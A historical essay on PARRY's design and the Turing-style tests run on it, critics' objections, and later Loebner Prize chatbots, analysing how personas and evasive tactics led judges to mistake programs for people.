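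This answer is candid, but it doesn't explain the test results. If PARRY failed at being a person, psychiatrists asked to choose between it and a person should have been able to tell, yet they scored 51 per cent, about what guessing would produce. One possibility is that the paranoia, or the role of patient, hid the program's failings, which is close to what Weizenbaum was saying. The other is that the test was too easy, which Colby half accepted. He called the machine-question "not a stringent test", because over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human". That may well be true, but it makes his own group's finding that experts could not tell the program from patients much less interesting.

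Colby called another objection "weighty". It held that the canned replies alone made the program sound paranoid, so the theory and the rules behind them were "excess baggage". He answered with the ratings for thought disorder on a scale of 0 to 9. RANDOM-PARRY scored 5.94, the patients 2.99 and a version of PARRY 3.78, so it did matter how the program chose its lines. The figures support him, though less strongly than they appear to. The 2.99 comes from the judges who rated RANDOM-PARRY. The 3.78 seems to come from a different group, who had placed PARRY 1.5 points above their own patients, so the gap between program and patient was about twice the 0.79 points these figures suggest.

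When critics charged that his tests were weak, Colby agreed that stronger ones were needed and asked the critics to propose some. He added that many models in artificial intelligence had barely been tested. That was a fair reply to Weizenbaum in particular, who had published no figures for DOCTOR.

In 1981, Colby gave three arguments against the objection that PARRY's simulated illness excused its bad replies. First, three clinicians had diagnosed early versions of PARRY as brain-damaged rather than paranoid, so paranoia did not excuse every mistake. Second, disturbed patients still keep to the subject of a conversation. Third, interviewers notice absurd replies at once.

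The first argument helps Colby by showing that clumsy language could lead psychiatrists to diagnose brain damage instead of paranoia, so they weren't calling anything that talked strangely paranoid. (His group had earlier counted two diagnoses of brain damage among the first 25 interviewers.) But it also hurts his case, because the clinicians who diagnosed brain damage still excused the clumsiness by attributing it to an illness that fitted it better.

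Colby was right that patients keep to the subject, as his own data show. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* reports a study in which psychiatrists and graduate students rated how well each respondent understood what the interviewer said. Patients averaged 7.42 out of 9, and the newest version of PARRY averaged 5.48. So real paranoid patients follow a conversation fairly well, and PARRY's lapses were not typical of them. A judge who knew this and was looking for a machine could have treated those lapses as a clue. Yet the psychiatrists who were asked to identify the machine knew such patients well, and their knowledge did not help them.

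People did notice absurd replies. The psychiatrist who called PARRY's remark about gangsters a non-sequitur then found an excuse for it. Colby's argument holds only if the interviewer both notices a bad reply and counts it against the program. In the 1971 interviews, nobody had mentioned a program, so the interviewer had no reason to count a bad reply against one.

### How much an illness can excuse

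A little arithmetic helps to show what a diagnosis can do for a program. Suppose that a program misses the point in 3 replies out of 10, a healthy man in 1 out of 50 and a paranoid patient in 1 out of 10. (The figures are invented.) A judge reads ten replies, of which three miss the point. If *q* is the human respondent's rate of missing, such an interview is

(0.3/*q*)³ × (0.7/(1 − *q*))⁷

times as probable from the program as from the human. Against the healthy man, that comes to about 320, and the judge should be nearly certain that he is reading a program. Against the patient it is only about 4.6, which leaves plenty of room for doubt.

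The doubt fades as the interview continues. After forty replies with twelve misses, the figure for the patient is about 470. The calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the others and that the judge knows all the rates, which no psychiatrist in 1972 did for programs. Still, it shows how PARRY differs from the disconnected teletype. A mute patient and a dead machine produce the same silence, so waiting longer doesn't help a judge tell them apart. PARRY missed the point more often than patients did, so its diagnosis could only delay discovery. A few short transcripts, read by people who couldn't ask further questions, were about the best conditions it could have had.

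Weizenbaum had the stronger argument about whether PARRY could pass for a human being. Some psychiatrists noticed PARRY's lapses, but others could not use them to identify the computer. The most natural explanation is that they attributed the lapses to illness, although the computer scientists, who had no clinical experience to mislead them, did no better. The computer scientists may have relied on the popular idea of a madman, or the transcripts may have been too short to tell.

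His objection is much weaker against the claim Colby cared about most, that psychiatrists recognised paranoia in the program. They would not have diagnosed it in a machine that stayed silent or merely missed the point. The judges of 1971 did not see paranoia in everyone, so PARRY had to print accusations, suspicions and hints of a plot to get its ratings. The objection about canned replies is correct that programmers had written these lines, but an excuse for bad answers could not have produced them.

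Colby and Weizenbaum could have settled part of this with a simple experiment. Colby's group was already mailing transcripts to psychiatrists by the hundred. He could have told half the readers that the respondent was a patient and the other half that he was a healthy post office clerk, then asked them all whether they were reading a computer. If readers were excusing PARRY's mistakes because of the diagnosis, the second group should have identified PARRY as a computer more often. Colby's published tests of those years never varied the description, and Weizenbaum ran no tests of PARRY.

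## PARRY rebuilt and interviewed again, 1974–1981

Three months after Colby answered his critics, *The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions in a Model of Paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1974) described a new version of the program and how it would decide what to say. This work led to PARRY 2 and PARRY 3. Bill Faught and Roger Parkison were research assistants in computer science at Stanford, while Colby had moved to UCLA. Psychiatrists later questioned PARRY 2 themselves, in the kind of test that Colby had expected the 1971 program to fail.

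The 1971 program mixed the rules for ordinary conversation with the rules for paranoia, which made both hard to change. In the new design, the patient drew conclusions, formed aims and chose replies through normal processes, which a separate set of paranoid processes modified. In principle, a programmer could remove the paranoia and leave an ordinary man who liked horse racing and had once quarrelled with a bookie. Interviews with this version would have shown how much of PARRY's success depended on the paranoia.

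### Blaming others to avoid shame

The 1971 program simulated a man who already believed in a plot, but it had no procedure to explain why he blamed other people. Colby's theory was that he did so to avoid shame. A paranoid person, in this view, constantly looks for signs that he is inadequate but would find it humiliating to accept them, so he protects himself by deciding that somebody else is at fault.

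Faught and his colleagues turned this into a procedure. The program searches each remark, and anything it has inferred from the remark, for evidence that the patient is inadequate in his actions, wishes or condition. When it finds some, it simulates admitting the fault, as a person might imagine owning up before doing it. If the simulation predicts humiliation, the program drops the admission and simulates blaming someone else. That simulation predicts no humiliation, so the program blames someone else.

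Suppose a psychiatrist asks the patient why he lost so much money at the track. The patient might have to admit that he bets badly. According to Colby's theory, he imagines giving this answer, senses the humiliation it would bring, and says instead that the races are crooked. This defends him against the humiliation, but it also leaves him believing that there are more crooks in the world.

The patient's goals make this worse. One of them is to get help, which gives him a reason to talk, since he has to find out what the interviewer can do for him and whether the interviewer wants to help. But accepting a psychiatrist's help means admitting that something is wrong. The paranoid mode blocks that kind of admission, so the interview also gives him a reason to be on his guard.

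*Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*, a later review of computational ideas about psychosis, describes explanations similar to Colby's as the prevailing ones of the time. These psychodynamic theories explained symptoms as defences against painful thoughts or feelings. Colby's contribution was to write one out in enough detail for a computer to follow, rather than to discover it by building PARRY.

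Faught and colleagues also changed the rebuilt program's emotions, keeping fear and anger but replacing mistrust with shame. They took all three from a list of eight primary emotions by the psychologist Silvan Tomkins and considered the other five less important for simulating paranoia. The program now used a set of beliefs about the interviewer, which could change separately, instead of a single number for mistrust.

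### Understanding the question

In *Modeling a paranoid mind*, Colby (1981) described the finished system as two modules. A parser converted the interviewer's English into a form the program could use, and an interpretation-action module decided how to respond. The parser had about 4,500 word stems (the part that "gamble", "gambled" and "gambling" share) and about 2,000 patterns for recognising concepts. DOCTOR's longest keyword list in 1966 had about fifty entries.

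The parser still matched patterns, but it fixed several weaknesses of the earlier program. In 1971, Sylvia Weber had to retype psychiatrists' misspelled messages before PARRY could use them. The 1974 program could correct some spelling mistakes itself. It also counted the corrections and the words it had failed to recognise, and used these counts to estimate how reliable its interpretation of the sentence was.

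The new program also handled short follow-up questions better, such as the "How do you mean?" that had drawn a senseless reply in 1971. After each reply, it prepared a list of the brief questions that might come next and what each would mean. Faught and colleagues gave the list for the reply "I am in the Palo Alto VA hospital" (a hospital for military veterans).

| The interviewer types | The program reads it as |
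|---|---|
| "Where?" | A question about the hospital's location |
| "Why?" | A question about his reason for being there |
| "How long?" | A question about the length of his stay so far |
| "Tell me more" | A request to describe the hospital further |

DOCTOR can't do this because it keeps no record of what its last reply was about. The method still requires the programmers to foresee the follow-up questions to each canned reply. But psychiatrists ask many such questions, and each correct answer makes the patient seem to have been listening.

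The program also checked the tone of each message. In "How do you like the lousy hospital?", the parser could ignore "lousy" and still find the right factual answer. A separate step looked for friendly words such as "nice" and "please" and unfriendly ones such as "lousy", "peculiar" and swearwords, so PARRY could answer the question and still count "lousy" against the interviewer. The measure was crude, since a psychiatrist who called the hospital lousy might well have been taking the patient's side.

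### What PARRY believes about the interviewer

The program had about 50 beliefs in 1974 and about 80 by 1981. They covered only what could change during an interview, such as the interviewer's character and intentions, how the conversation was going, and the patient's own state, and left out the patient's past and settled facts about the world. A psychiatrist could therefore change PARRY's opinion of him, but these rules gave him no way to persuade it that the quarrel with the bookie had never happened.

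Each belief has a value from 0 (no information) to 10 (enough evidence to treat it as true). The program stores a belief and its opposite separately, so one value measures the evidence that the interviewer wants to help and another the evidence that he doesn't. Two more measure the evidence for and against his wanting to harm the patient.

PARRY keeps separate values for how far the psychiatrist seems a friend and how far he seems an enemy. A single scale would have been simpler, but kind remarks would have cancelled out threatening ones. With two values, the psychiatrist's remarks can raise both. If both reach 10, the program records the contradiction but does nothing about it. A person may well feel both ways about his psychiatrist, but PARRY's conflict persists because the programmers had not written a way to resolve it.

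About 150 inference rules changed these values in the 1974 version. Each rule had one or more conditions, such as the interviewer having just said a certain thing, the program holding a certain belief, or an emotion having reached a certain strength. If all the conditions were met, the rule either set a belief to 10 or added some evidence for it. A new belief could meet the conditions of other rules, so the program kept applying rules until it had drawn every conclusion it could.

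In an example with invented numbers, the belief that the interviewer wants to harm the patient stands at 7, and a rude question raises it to 9. The program still counts the belief as not true, so a rule that requires the interviewer not to be harmful can still apply. At 10 the belief becomes true, and the program stops using that rule and tries any others that depend on the interviewer being harmful. To the psychiatrist, the patient seems to have turned against him over a trifle, although the evidence had been building up for some time.

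The rules also took into account how long the interview had lasted, how polite the interviewer had been, how often he had introduced a new topic, and whether he or the program was dominating the conversation. The 1971 program had responded mainly to particular words and subjects. The new one could also respond to overly persistent questioning, even if no single question was offensive.

Colby called the part of PARRY that dealt with the interviewer the object system. By 1981 the design also included a metasystem, which evaluated how well the object system was achieving its aims. Both used production rules, which are instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do this".

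### "I find you interesting"

Colby gave the remark "I find you interesting" as an example of how the patient's emotional state changes the program's response. PARRY interprets the same words unfavorably if shame is high and favorably if enjoyment is high. Enjoyment was added after the 1974 version, which had three other emotions.

The theory suggests how such a harmless remark could offend. A psychiatrist who says he finds a patient interesting may mean that he enjoys talking to him or that the patient is an unusual case. A man who already feels ashamed is looking for signs that something is wrong with him, so he is likely to settle on the second meaning. Accepting it would mean agreeing that he is a curiosity, so he finds fault with the psychiatrist instead and decides that the psychiatrist is mocking him or after something.

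Under the 1974 rules, this interpretation would add evidence that the interviewer means harm. It could also raise anger or fear, which would favour a defensive reply. When the patient is enjoying the conversation, the same sentence can count as evidence of goodwill, and he has a reason to keep talking.

The 1971 program had a simpler version of this effect, in which a compliment raised anger once mistrust was high enough, but it included no explanation of why a compliment should hurt. DOCTOR has neither. Under the rules Weizenbaum published, its first reply to "I find you interesting" would be "Perhaps in your fantasy we find each other", regardless of how the user had treated it earlier.

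### Waiting to tell the story

After updating its beliefs and emotions, the program chooses an intention, or aim for its next reply. The choice depends on the interviewer's last sentence and the program's current beliefs, emotions, and existing intentions. If two intentions conflict, the program follows the more important one. It then looks for an action that would serve the intention and prints a suitable reply. The 1981 version chose from about 1,800 canned replies.

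Faught and colleagues wanted to get away from programs that only respond to a stimulus, and they included the earlier PARRY among these. In their design, the patient's emotions motivate his replies. The interviewer's question still matters, but mostly because it affects his beliefs and mood.

The best example is the bookie story. PARRY has an intention to tell it, which can wait while the psychiatrist asks about other things. When the conversation reaches a lull, PARRY acts on that intention and brings up the story unprompted. The story gives the patient something he wants from the conversation.

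PARRY's storytelling is the clearest case of initiative in either program. The story is the patient's own, and the program waits for a suitable moment to tell it. DOCTOR's question about the bullies and the boyfriend also brought back something from earlier, but that was the user's own remark, and a counter determined when it returned.

As in 1971, PARRY could refuse a question or end the interview. In the new design, these actions served the patient's intentions, such as reducing unpleasant emotions. A patient who felt frightened or ashamed could do that by leaving.

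Colby remarked that other conversational programs had no purposes of their own. This fairly describes DOCTOR, which gives the same sort of answer whether or not the conversation is making progress. The 1974 paper was more careful, acknowledging that some earlier simulations had goals but objecting that they mostly solved abstract problems and had neither emotions nor self-interest.

PARRY's purposes were its own only in the limited sense that they belonged to the simulated patient and affected when he spoke and what he avoided. Its programmers chose all of those purposes and wrote the sentences that expressed them. The program could select when to tell the bookie story, but it could not choose a different story because it would serve the patient better.

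### Five psychiatrists, ten judgments

The psychiatrist Jon Heiser and Colby's group tested PARRY 2 in direct interviews and published the results around 1980. Five psychiatrists each interviewed one patient and the program through a terminal. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the two were a few days apart. Unlike the interviewers of 1971, these psychiatrists knew that they might be talking to a computer. Five of their ten judgments were right.

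According to one later summary, ten psychiatrists took part and five of them judged both respondents to be paranoid. It doesn't report what the other five thought. Five psychiatrists making ten judgments would account for both figures. If that is what happened, every interviewer recognised PARRY's paranoia, whether or not he took the program for a man.

This was the hardest test PARRY had faced. The psychiatrists could ask their own questions, follow up on a strange answer, and continue long enough to collect several mistakes. In the earlier tests, the people who had to identify the computer could do none of this. The weakest earlier evidence came from people reading short transcripts, and PARRY did about as well in this harder test.

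The result is also from a very small experiment. If psychiatrists judge correctly with probability *p*, and each judgment is independent of the others, the chance of exactly five correct judgments out of ten is

252 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁵.

The number 252 is the number of ways to choose which five of the ten are correct.

| True rate of correct judgments | Chance of exactly five right |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent (guessing) | 24.6 per cent |
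| 60 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 10.3 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.15 per cent |

The table is fairly good evidence that PARRY 2 wasn't obvious to psychiatrists. If they had been right nine times in ten, a score of five would have been extremely unlikely. But the result hardly distinguishes guessing from 60 per cent accuracy, and it favours guessing over 70 per cent accuracy by only about 2.4 to 1. Ten judgments therefore can't show whether PARRY 2 met Turing's standard of 70 per cent. Heiser would have needed about 47 independent judgments to have a good chance of telling 70 per cent accuracy from guessing.

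The abstract of Colby's 1981 article goes further. It describes clinicians as "unable to make the relevant distinctions" and gives this as the reason for considering the simulation a success. Five psychiatrists may have been unable to make these distinctions on that occasion, but with so few judgments, it is quite possible that psychiatrists in general could have made them more often than not.

The total also combines two kinds of success, since a judge could be right by calling PARRY a computer or by calling the patient human. If all five psychiatrists had called both respondents human, they would have scored five right and five wrong, and PARRY would have fooled all of them. If they had called both respondents computers, the score would have been the same, but all of them would have detected PARRY.

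Neither extreme need have happened, but the total shows that at least one psychiatrist gave the same verdict on both respondents. In Turing's game, the interrogator knows that exactly one respondent is a machine, so he must be right about both or wrong about both. Five judges working that way would have made an even number of correct judgments, but the psychiatrists made five. Their test was easier for the program than Turing's, because a judge who couldn't decide was free to call both respondents human.

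The psychiatrists also had to make a diagnosis while deciding whether they were talking to a person, and a diagnostic interview leads towards the subjects PARRY handled best. A psychiatrist who spent the time asking about the patient's fears would learn much more about his illness than about whether the patient could discuss anything else.

The experiment also could not show whether PARRY 2 was convincing because of its story or its paranoia. PARRY 2 gave better follow-up answers, had more consistent emotions and had a story to tell, but its paranoia still excused its mistakes. Heiser and his colleagues seem to have known that this kind of test had limits. *Cognitive therapy of paranoid conditions* (Colby, Faught and Parkison, 1979) listed their paper as forthcoming under the title "Testing Turing's Test", and the paper's published subtitle concerned the limitations of Turing-like tests for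 judging simulations.

### Kochen: what happened off the subject

Colby's 1981 article appeared with comments from other researchers, some of whom returned to the program itself instead of arguing about the test. The information scientist Manfred Kochen supplied transcripts in which PARRY failed when the conversation moved away from its subject. The psychiatrists in Heiser's experiment could also have changed the subject, but their job gave them little reason to.

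Colby wrote in his abstract that the parser tried to understand clinicians who used "unrestricted natural language". The language was unrestricted in that nobody told the clinicians which words to use, but PARRY couldn't understand everything they typed. Two thousand patterns can cover many ways of asking about a man's health, job, family and enemies, but they soon fail on unrelated questions, such as how to boil an egg.

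Paranoia doesn't explain that kind of failure well. A man who thinks the Mafia is after him may refuse to discuss his bookie, but he can usually still talk about everyday things like breakfast. In the study Colby reported in 1974, raters found that real patients understood their interviewers well, and better than PARRY did. A few questions about everyday matters might therefore have revealed more than another half-hour of questions about the underworld.

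Colby had conceded in 1974 that PARRY failed as a simulation of a person. In 1981 he again presented the program as a model for a psychiatric diagnostic interview, which would mean that Kochen had asked it to do something it was never built for.

This answer defends PARRY as a model of a paranoid interview, but not as a program that could pass for a man. The more Colby relied on the interview setting to define what PARRY should be able to do, the less its success there could show about how it would perform elsewhere. Kochen's transcripts are the best evidence from these years that more varied questions would have exposed it as a program.

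### Abelson: compare the mistakes

Robert Abelson, the psychologist whose scheme Colby had adapted for his first test, proposed checking whether real patients misread the same remarks that PARRY did, and in the same way, instead of asking whether PARRY seemed as paranoid as a patient overall.

Suppose that PARRY and a group of patients receive the same 100 harmless remarks, and that the program and the group each take 15 as hostile. They would look alike on a general rating of suspiciousness. But if their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect them to share only about two, because 15 per cent of 15 is 2.25. If they shared ten or twelve, Colby could argue that his rules had captured something about which remarks a paranoid person finds threatening.

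The proposal could also separate paranoia from poor language handling, which had been a problem in the dispute since 1972. The shame theory predicts that patients will take offence at remarks that hint at some inadequacy, whereas a parser makes mistakes because of things like an unknown word or a sentence with two clauses. If PARRY took offence at remarks that no patient minded, and it had parsed those remarks wrongly, its hostility would have come from the parser.

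Abelson's comparison would have suited Colby's own aims. Colby's ratings on separate scales had shown, for instance, that PARRY was too mistrustful, but not which replies made it seem so. With a list of remarks that PARRY misread and patients did not, his programmers would have known where to start.

A bad program would also have been less likely to pass. Over enough remarks, RANDOM-PARRY's hostile replies would have matched those of real patients only by chance.

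### Gunderson: the same replies from a different process

The philosopher Keith Gunderson objected that matching a person's output doesn't reveal the process that produced it. He had made a similar point about Turing's game in 1964. In his example, a man puts his foot through an opening in a wall and tries to tell by feel whether a man or a woman has stepped on his toe. Somebody then replaces one of the two with a machine that drops a rock on the toe. The man may be unable to tell the difference, but nobody would conclude that the machine had stepped on his toe.

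The objection is stronger against PARRY than against many other programs, because Colby wanted to explain a mental illness. Another programmer could write a program that used PARRY's 1,800 replies but chose among them by a theory that did not involve shame, such as one that treated any unexpected remark as a threat. If both programs accused the interviewer at the same moments, psychiatrists would rate them equally paranoid, and the interview could not show which theory was right.

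Colby responded by limiting his claim. He considered the simulation successful in terms of functional equivalence, meaning that the program and a patient give the same sort of reply to the same sort of question. He treated structural equivalence, meaning that the two also have the same inner workings, as a separate issue. His group had made a similar concession in 1971.

This position is consistent, but it weakens the case for the shame theory. The theory describes what happens inside a person between hearing a remark and making an accusation, and functional equivalence leaves that open. A successful interview shows that a program built on the theory can produce paranoid replies. Failure to produce them would count against the theory, but other theories might produce them just as well.

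Treating patients could test the theory better than interviewing PARRY again and comparing transcripts. If shame causes the accusations, reducing a patient's sensitivity to humiliation should make him less suspicious. By 1979, Colby and colleagues were using the model to suggest ways of treating paranoid conditions with cognitive therapy, which tries to change the beliefs and habits of thought behind a patient's distress. A trial of those suggestions could have produced evidence for or against the theory.

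## Chatbot contests, 1989–2014: programs that steer the conversation

PARRY took the initiative in conversation and played a character from whom a listener expects odd answers. A programmer could in principle supply either feature without the other. From the late 1980s, other programmers built characters who talked about hockey, Bill Clinton or a stolen radio, and entered many of them in contests where judges had to tell programs from people. Comparing these programs is a rough way to find out which feature mattered more.

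### Who said that PARRY had something to say

In 1995 Güzeldere and Franchi published *Dialogues with colorful personalities of early AI*, which presents conversations with ELIZA, PARRY and RACTER, a zany storytelling program of the 1980s. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (Pereira, Coheur and colleagues, 2016) quotes their remark that "PARRY's strategy is somewhat the reverse of ELIZA's." In that remark they contrast the two strategies but do not claim that PARRY's is more convincing.

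Pereira and colleagues report that in 1994 Michael Mauldin, who coined the word "chatterbot", listed three tricks PARRY used: admitting ignorance, changing the subject, and telling small stories about the Mafia.

Wilks and Catizone, two researchers at the University of Sheffield, made the argument explicitly in *Human-Computer Conversation* (1999). They wrote that PARRY "had something to say, just as people do, and did not simply react", a quality ELIZA "so clearly lacked". They called the idea a hunch, and they had a stake in it because the Sheffield group had helped to build a contest winner based on it.

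Their hunch combines two claims. The first is that people want things from a conversation, so a program that seems to want something resembles a person. The second is that a program that keeps talking leaves the judge less time to ask questions it can't answer. If the second is right, initiative works partly by weakening the test. Wilks and Catizone also accepted the older explanation, that PARRY's "zanier misunderstandings could always be taken as further evidence of mental disturbance". They thought RACTER held people's attention without that excuse, by being so entertaining that many users didn't want to interrupt.

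### Strangers who expected a person

In 1987 Mark Humphrys, a student at University College Dublin, wrote his own version of ELIZA, which insulted users, asked about their love lives and expressed disbelief at their answers. Humphrys (2008), in *How my program passed the Turing Test*, recalls, without giving figures, that fellow students preferred it to the usual bland therapist, though they knew it was a program. Both programs used the same pattern matching, so the difference was in their scripted replies.

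In 1989 Humphrys connected the program, now called MGonz, to his account on BITNET, a network linking universities, so that it answered messages while he was away. On 2 May somebody at Drake University in Iowa wrote to him and kept chatting with the program for an hour and a half. The transcript that Humphrys published shows the program giving orders from its first reply, which told the user to stop being cryptic and speak in full sentences. The user later complained that it sounded like a robot, but he supposed that Humphrys had stored the repeated phrases on special keys, and he went on arguing.

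MGonz had no aim and no memory of its earlier questions. It first asked about sex because the user had typed "there", which happened to match its list of sex words. The user then kept the subject going, which made the program seem persistent. Its rudeness also excused its irrelevant replies, since nobody expects an abusive stranger to answer politely or to the point.

The evidence is a single conversation, which Humphrys chose because it was remarkable. Other people who stumbled on the program left at once. Nobody asked the man at Drake what he thought he was talking to, and he had no reason to look for a machine. Humphrys attributed much of the program's effect to surprise, noting that friends who knew about it soon got bored.

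Mauldin's program Julia also talked with people who weren't expecting a machine. From 1990 it logged into MUDs, text-based virtual worlds in which players typed to one another. In July 1992 a player identified as Barry in the published log spent 13 days trying to seduce it. When he asked how it could answer so fast, Julia printed the stock line "I have PMS today". Barry took this as a medical excuse and promised not to bother it during "this chemical imbalance". Mauldin told Time that Barry had mistaken the program's brush-offs for coyness.

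Julia took the lead by talking about ice hockey, its topic for a contest that year, and often fell back on the subject when it couldn't interpret a remark. In *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her*, Leonard Foner interviewed a player called Lara, who had met Julia a few days earlier and didn't know it was a program. Lara described Julia as a big fan of the Pittsburgh Penguins who, strangely, had never heard of the Stanley Cup, the sport's main trophy. She wondered whether Julia had a condition such as Down's syndrome, and she started avoiding it because it talked only about hockey.

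She recognised that Julia was a program later, when it kept repeating its questions. Foner concluded that until then she had thought Julia was a boring human. Julia's fixed topic had not exposed it as a program, but it had made her want to leave, which was a failure for a program meant to help newcomers find their way around.

### A reflecting program wins the first contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test and a smaller annual prize for the most humanlike entry. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Weizenbaum sat on the prize committee, and Colby entered a program.

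Ten judges without computing expertise talked with six programs and two people, for about seven minutes each. Shieber, who served as a referee, describes two rules that helped the programs. Each respondent had a single declared topic, and judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The judges ranked the respondents and drew a line between those they thought were people and those they thought were programs.

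Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won, and five of the ten judges placed it among the humans. It was closer to ELIZA than to PARRY. When a judge asked for a joke to lift the clouds, it made a stock remark about the weather and asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". When Discover (1992) congratulated the program on its victory, it repeated the magazine's words in full, then added a question and an insult. Its jokes and insults set it apart from DOCTOR, but it had no story to tell and no subject of its own to raise.

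Weintraub had declared "whimsical conversation" as his program's topic, so replies that made no sense could pass as whimsical. Shieber pointed out that this is a style, not a topic. He called the strategy "parry's finesse", after Colby's program, and thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

A low-status character did not guarantee success, though. Another entry imitated a seven-year-old, whose mistakes would be easy to forgive, but only one judge took it for human. Colby's program, which discussed unhappy relationships, deceived two judges. These programs account for all eight cases in which a judge mistook a program for a person, so Julia, which competed that year in "small talk" and had given its age as 1 year and 10 months when asked, deceived nobody.

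Three judges also mistook a woman named Cynthia Clay for a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and at least one judge thought no human could know so much about him.

Some of the eight mistakes may have resulted from the scoring rules. The committee had told the judges to expect at least two humans, and equipment failures left exactly two. A judge who mistook one of them for a computer therefore had to call a program human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases.

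### The cleaner nobody wanted to hear about

In 1995 the contest dropped the restriction on topics. Thomas Whalen, who had won the year before, entered a character with both of PARRY's advantages. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) describes the character as a university cleaner who could barely read and worked nights, so he knew nothing about books, newspapers or evening television. He also had a story to tell, in which his boss thought he had stolen a radio and he was afraid of losing his job.

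The cleaner brought up his troubles in the second or third line, much as PARRY brought up the racetrack. In the excerpt Hutchens prints, he answers well as long as the judge asks about the job. Then he swears at the judge, and when the judge asks why, the program replies only "I don't know", "Huh?" and "Beats me". When the judge returns to the cleaning, the answers make sense again.

PC Therapist beat Whalen's program. He wrote afterwards that judges were very reluctant to discuss topics the program volunteered and preferred to introduce their own. They disliked "I don't know" more than an irrelevant reply. They agreed that his program had the best-defined personality of all the entries, but didn't count this as a sign of intelligence.

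This is the most direct evidence against the Sheffield hunch, and also shows why PARRY had done better. A psychiatrist who hears a patient mention crooked bookies has a professional reason to ask about them. The 1995 judges, most of them computer journalists, were trying to expose a program and had no reason to care about a radio.

Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer, studied Whalen's lessons and the transcripts of earlier contests, and gave himself one month to build an entry for 1996. He gave the program, HeX, his own name, home town and manner. It introduced new subjects at random intervals and had hundreds of templates for turning a sentence it couldn't handle into an irrelevant reply. Hutchens had found that word-for-word repetition gave programs away more than anything else, so he tried to prevent it. When asked what it did for a living, HeX replied, "Well, I know what I do, but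 I refuse to tell you!"

HeX won. Its character was an ordinary adult, with no illness or lack of education to excuse odd replies, which suggests that it won through personality rather than low expectations. But it also had the large stock of non sequiturs that Whalen had refused to use, so its victory can't show whether the personality or the non sequiturs were responsible.

### Catherine and the sculpture question

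CONVERSE, the 1997 winner, is the best test of whether taking the initiative makes a program convincing when its persona doesn't excuse its mistakes. It played Catherine, a 26-year-old magazine editor born in England and living in New York. Salon's *Machine Language* (1997), written by one of the judges, calls her articulate and well informed. A judge had no reason to forgive such a character for misunderstanding a simple question.

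Wilks and Catizone explain that the program kept control of the conversation by following scripts on 80 topics, including crime, religion and *The Simpsons*, and by ending its turns with a question wherever possible. A second component detected questions and looked up answers in a database of facts about Catherine and other people. The scripts and this component competed for each turn, and the programmers could adjust the weights to favour either one.

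Culy's *Comments on "Human-Computer Conversation"* gives the judges' rankings of the six respondents, with 1 as the most human. The table shows the human and the two best programs.

| Judge | Human | CONVERSE | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Mean | 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

All five judges ranked the human first, although The Independent reported that they could not tell whether CONVERSE was artificial. When the ranks are added up, CONVERSE came second with 14, just ahead of SEPO with 15. SEPO seems to have been the Australian entry that Wilks and Catizone remembered as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island and appealing for help. She had a strong reason to talk and a good excuse for not knowing things, yet she did no better than the educated adult CONVERSE played.

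Catherine kept to her script when Judge 2 tried to change the subject. The program opened with a story about a lesbian couple at a White House party and asked whether President Clinton had been embarrassed. The judge played along for two turns, then asked to talk about sculpture, but the program continued with Clinton's bad publicity. The judge asked about sculpture twice more, got more about Clinton each time, and ranked the program fifth. Wilks and Catizone had warned that a system that never leaves its script will inevitably give itself away.

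Another judge that year was glad to argue about politics with Catherine, according to notes on *Mind vs. Machine*, an article in *The Atlantic*. The same scripts could therefore produce a lively discussion or an exchange in which neither side responded to what the other said, depending on whether the judge cared about the subject.

The judge who wrote for Salon reported that Catherine "actually had the human ability to embarrass me". She grew fonder of another program, Barry Defacto, though she thought it neither the brightest nor the most convincing. As with ELIZA, a person could like a program without mistaking it for a human.

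### ALICE and Eugene Goostman

ALICE, a pattern-matching program in ELIZA's tradition, won the contest in 2000 and 2001. Pereira and colleagues note that it played no specific role and was meant to resemble people in general, without keeping to one subject. It therefore had neither a story like PARRY's nor a character who could excuse its errors. Its victories show only that it beat the other programs, and *History of Alice* acknowledges that no computer had ever ranked above the humans.

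One of its rivals in 2001 was Eugene Goostman, a program by Vladimir Veselov and his team. De Aenlle (2001) covered the event for the International Herald Tribune under the headline *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*. In the 2008 final, according to *Loebner Prize* (2019), Eugene fooled one of the twelve judges and a program called Elbot fooled three.

Eugene became famous at a separate University of Reading event in 2014, where it convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. The program played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. A boy that age may not know much, and someone writing in a second language may misread a question or phrase an answer strangely. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) mentions a teenager speaking his second language as one of the ways contestants covered misunderstandings and missing knowledge.

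If the other 67 per cent all identified Eugene as a program, the result narrowly meets Turing's 70 per cent standard. But Turing had not proposed that the machine imitate a child with limited English. The result also doesn't separate the effect of Eugene's age and nationality from the effect of the subjects he raised himself. Testing an adult version of the program on the same judges would have helped to separate them.

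### Did the contests reward evasion?

After the 1991 contest, Shieber asked Weintraub, whose program had won, how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but Shieber pointed out that this broke the rule against trickery. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, but that broke the rule too, and he couldn't think of a permitted method.

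Shieber concluded that the contest rewarded superficial tricks. He imagined a prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, awarded every year to whoever got highest. The first winner would put springs on his shoes, and the next would build bigger springs, because nobody could invent the wing in a year. According to Hutchens, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky offered $100 to anyone who could stop what he called an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". Loebner replied that whoever won the grand prize would end the contest, so Minsky would have to pay the winner and was now a co-sponsor. Salon (2003) reported that academics were by then openly boycotting the event.

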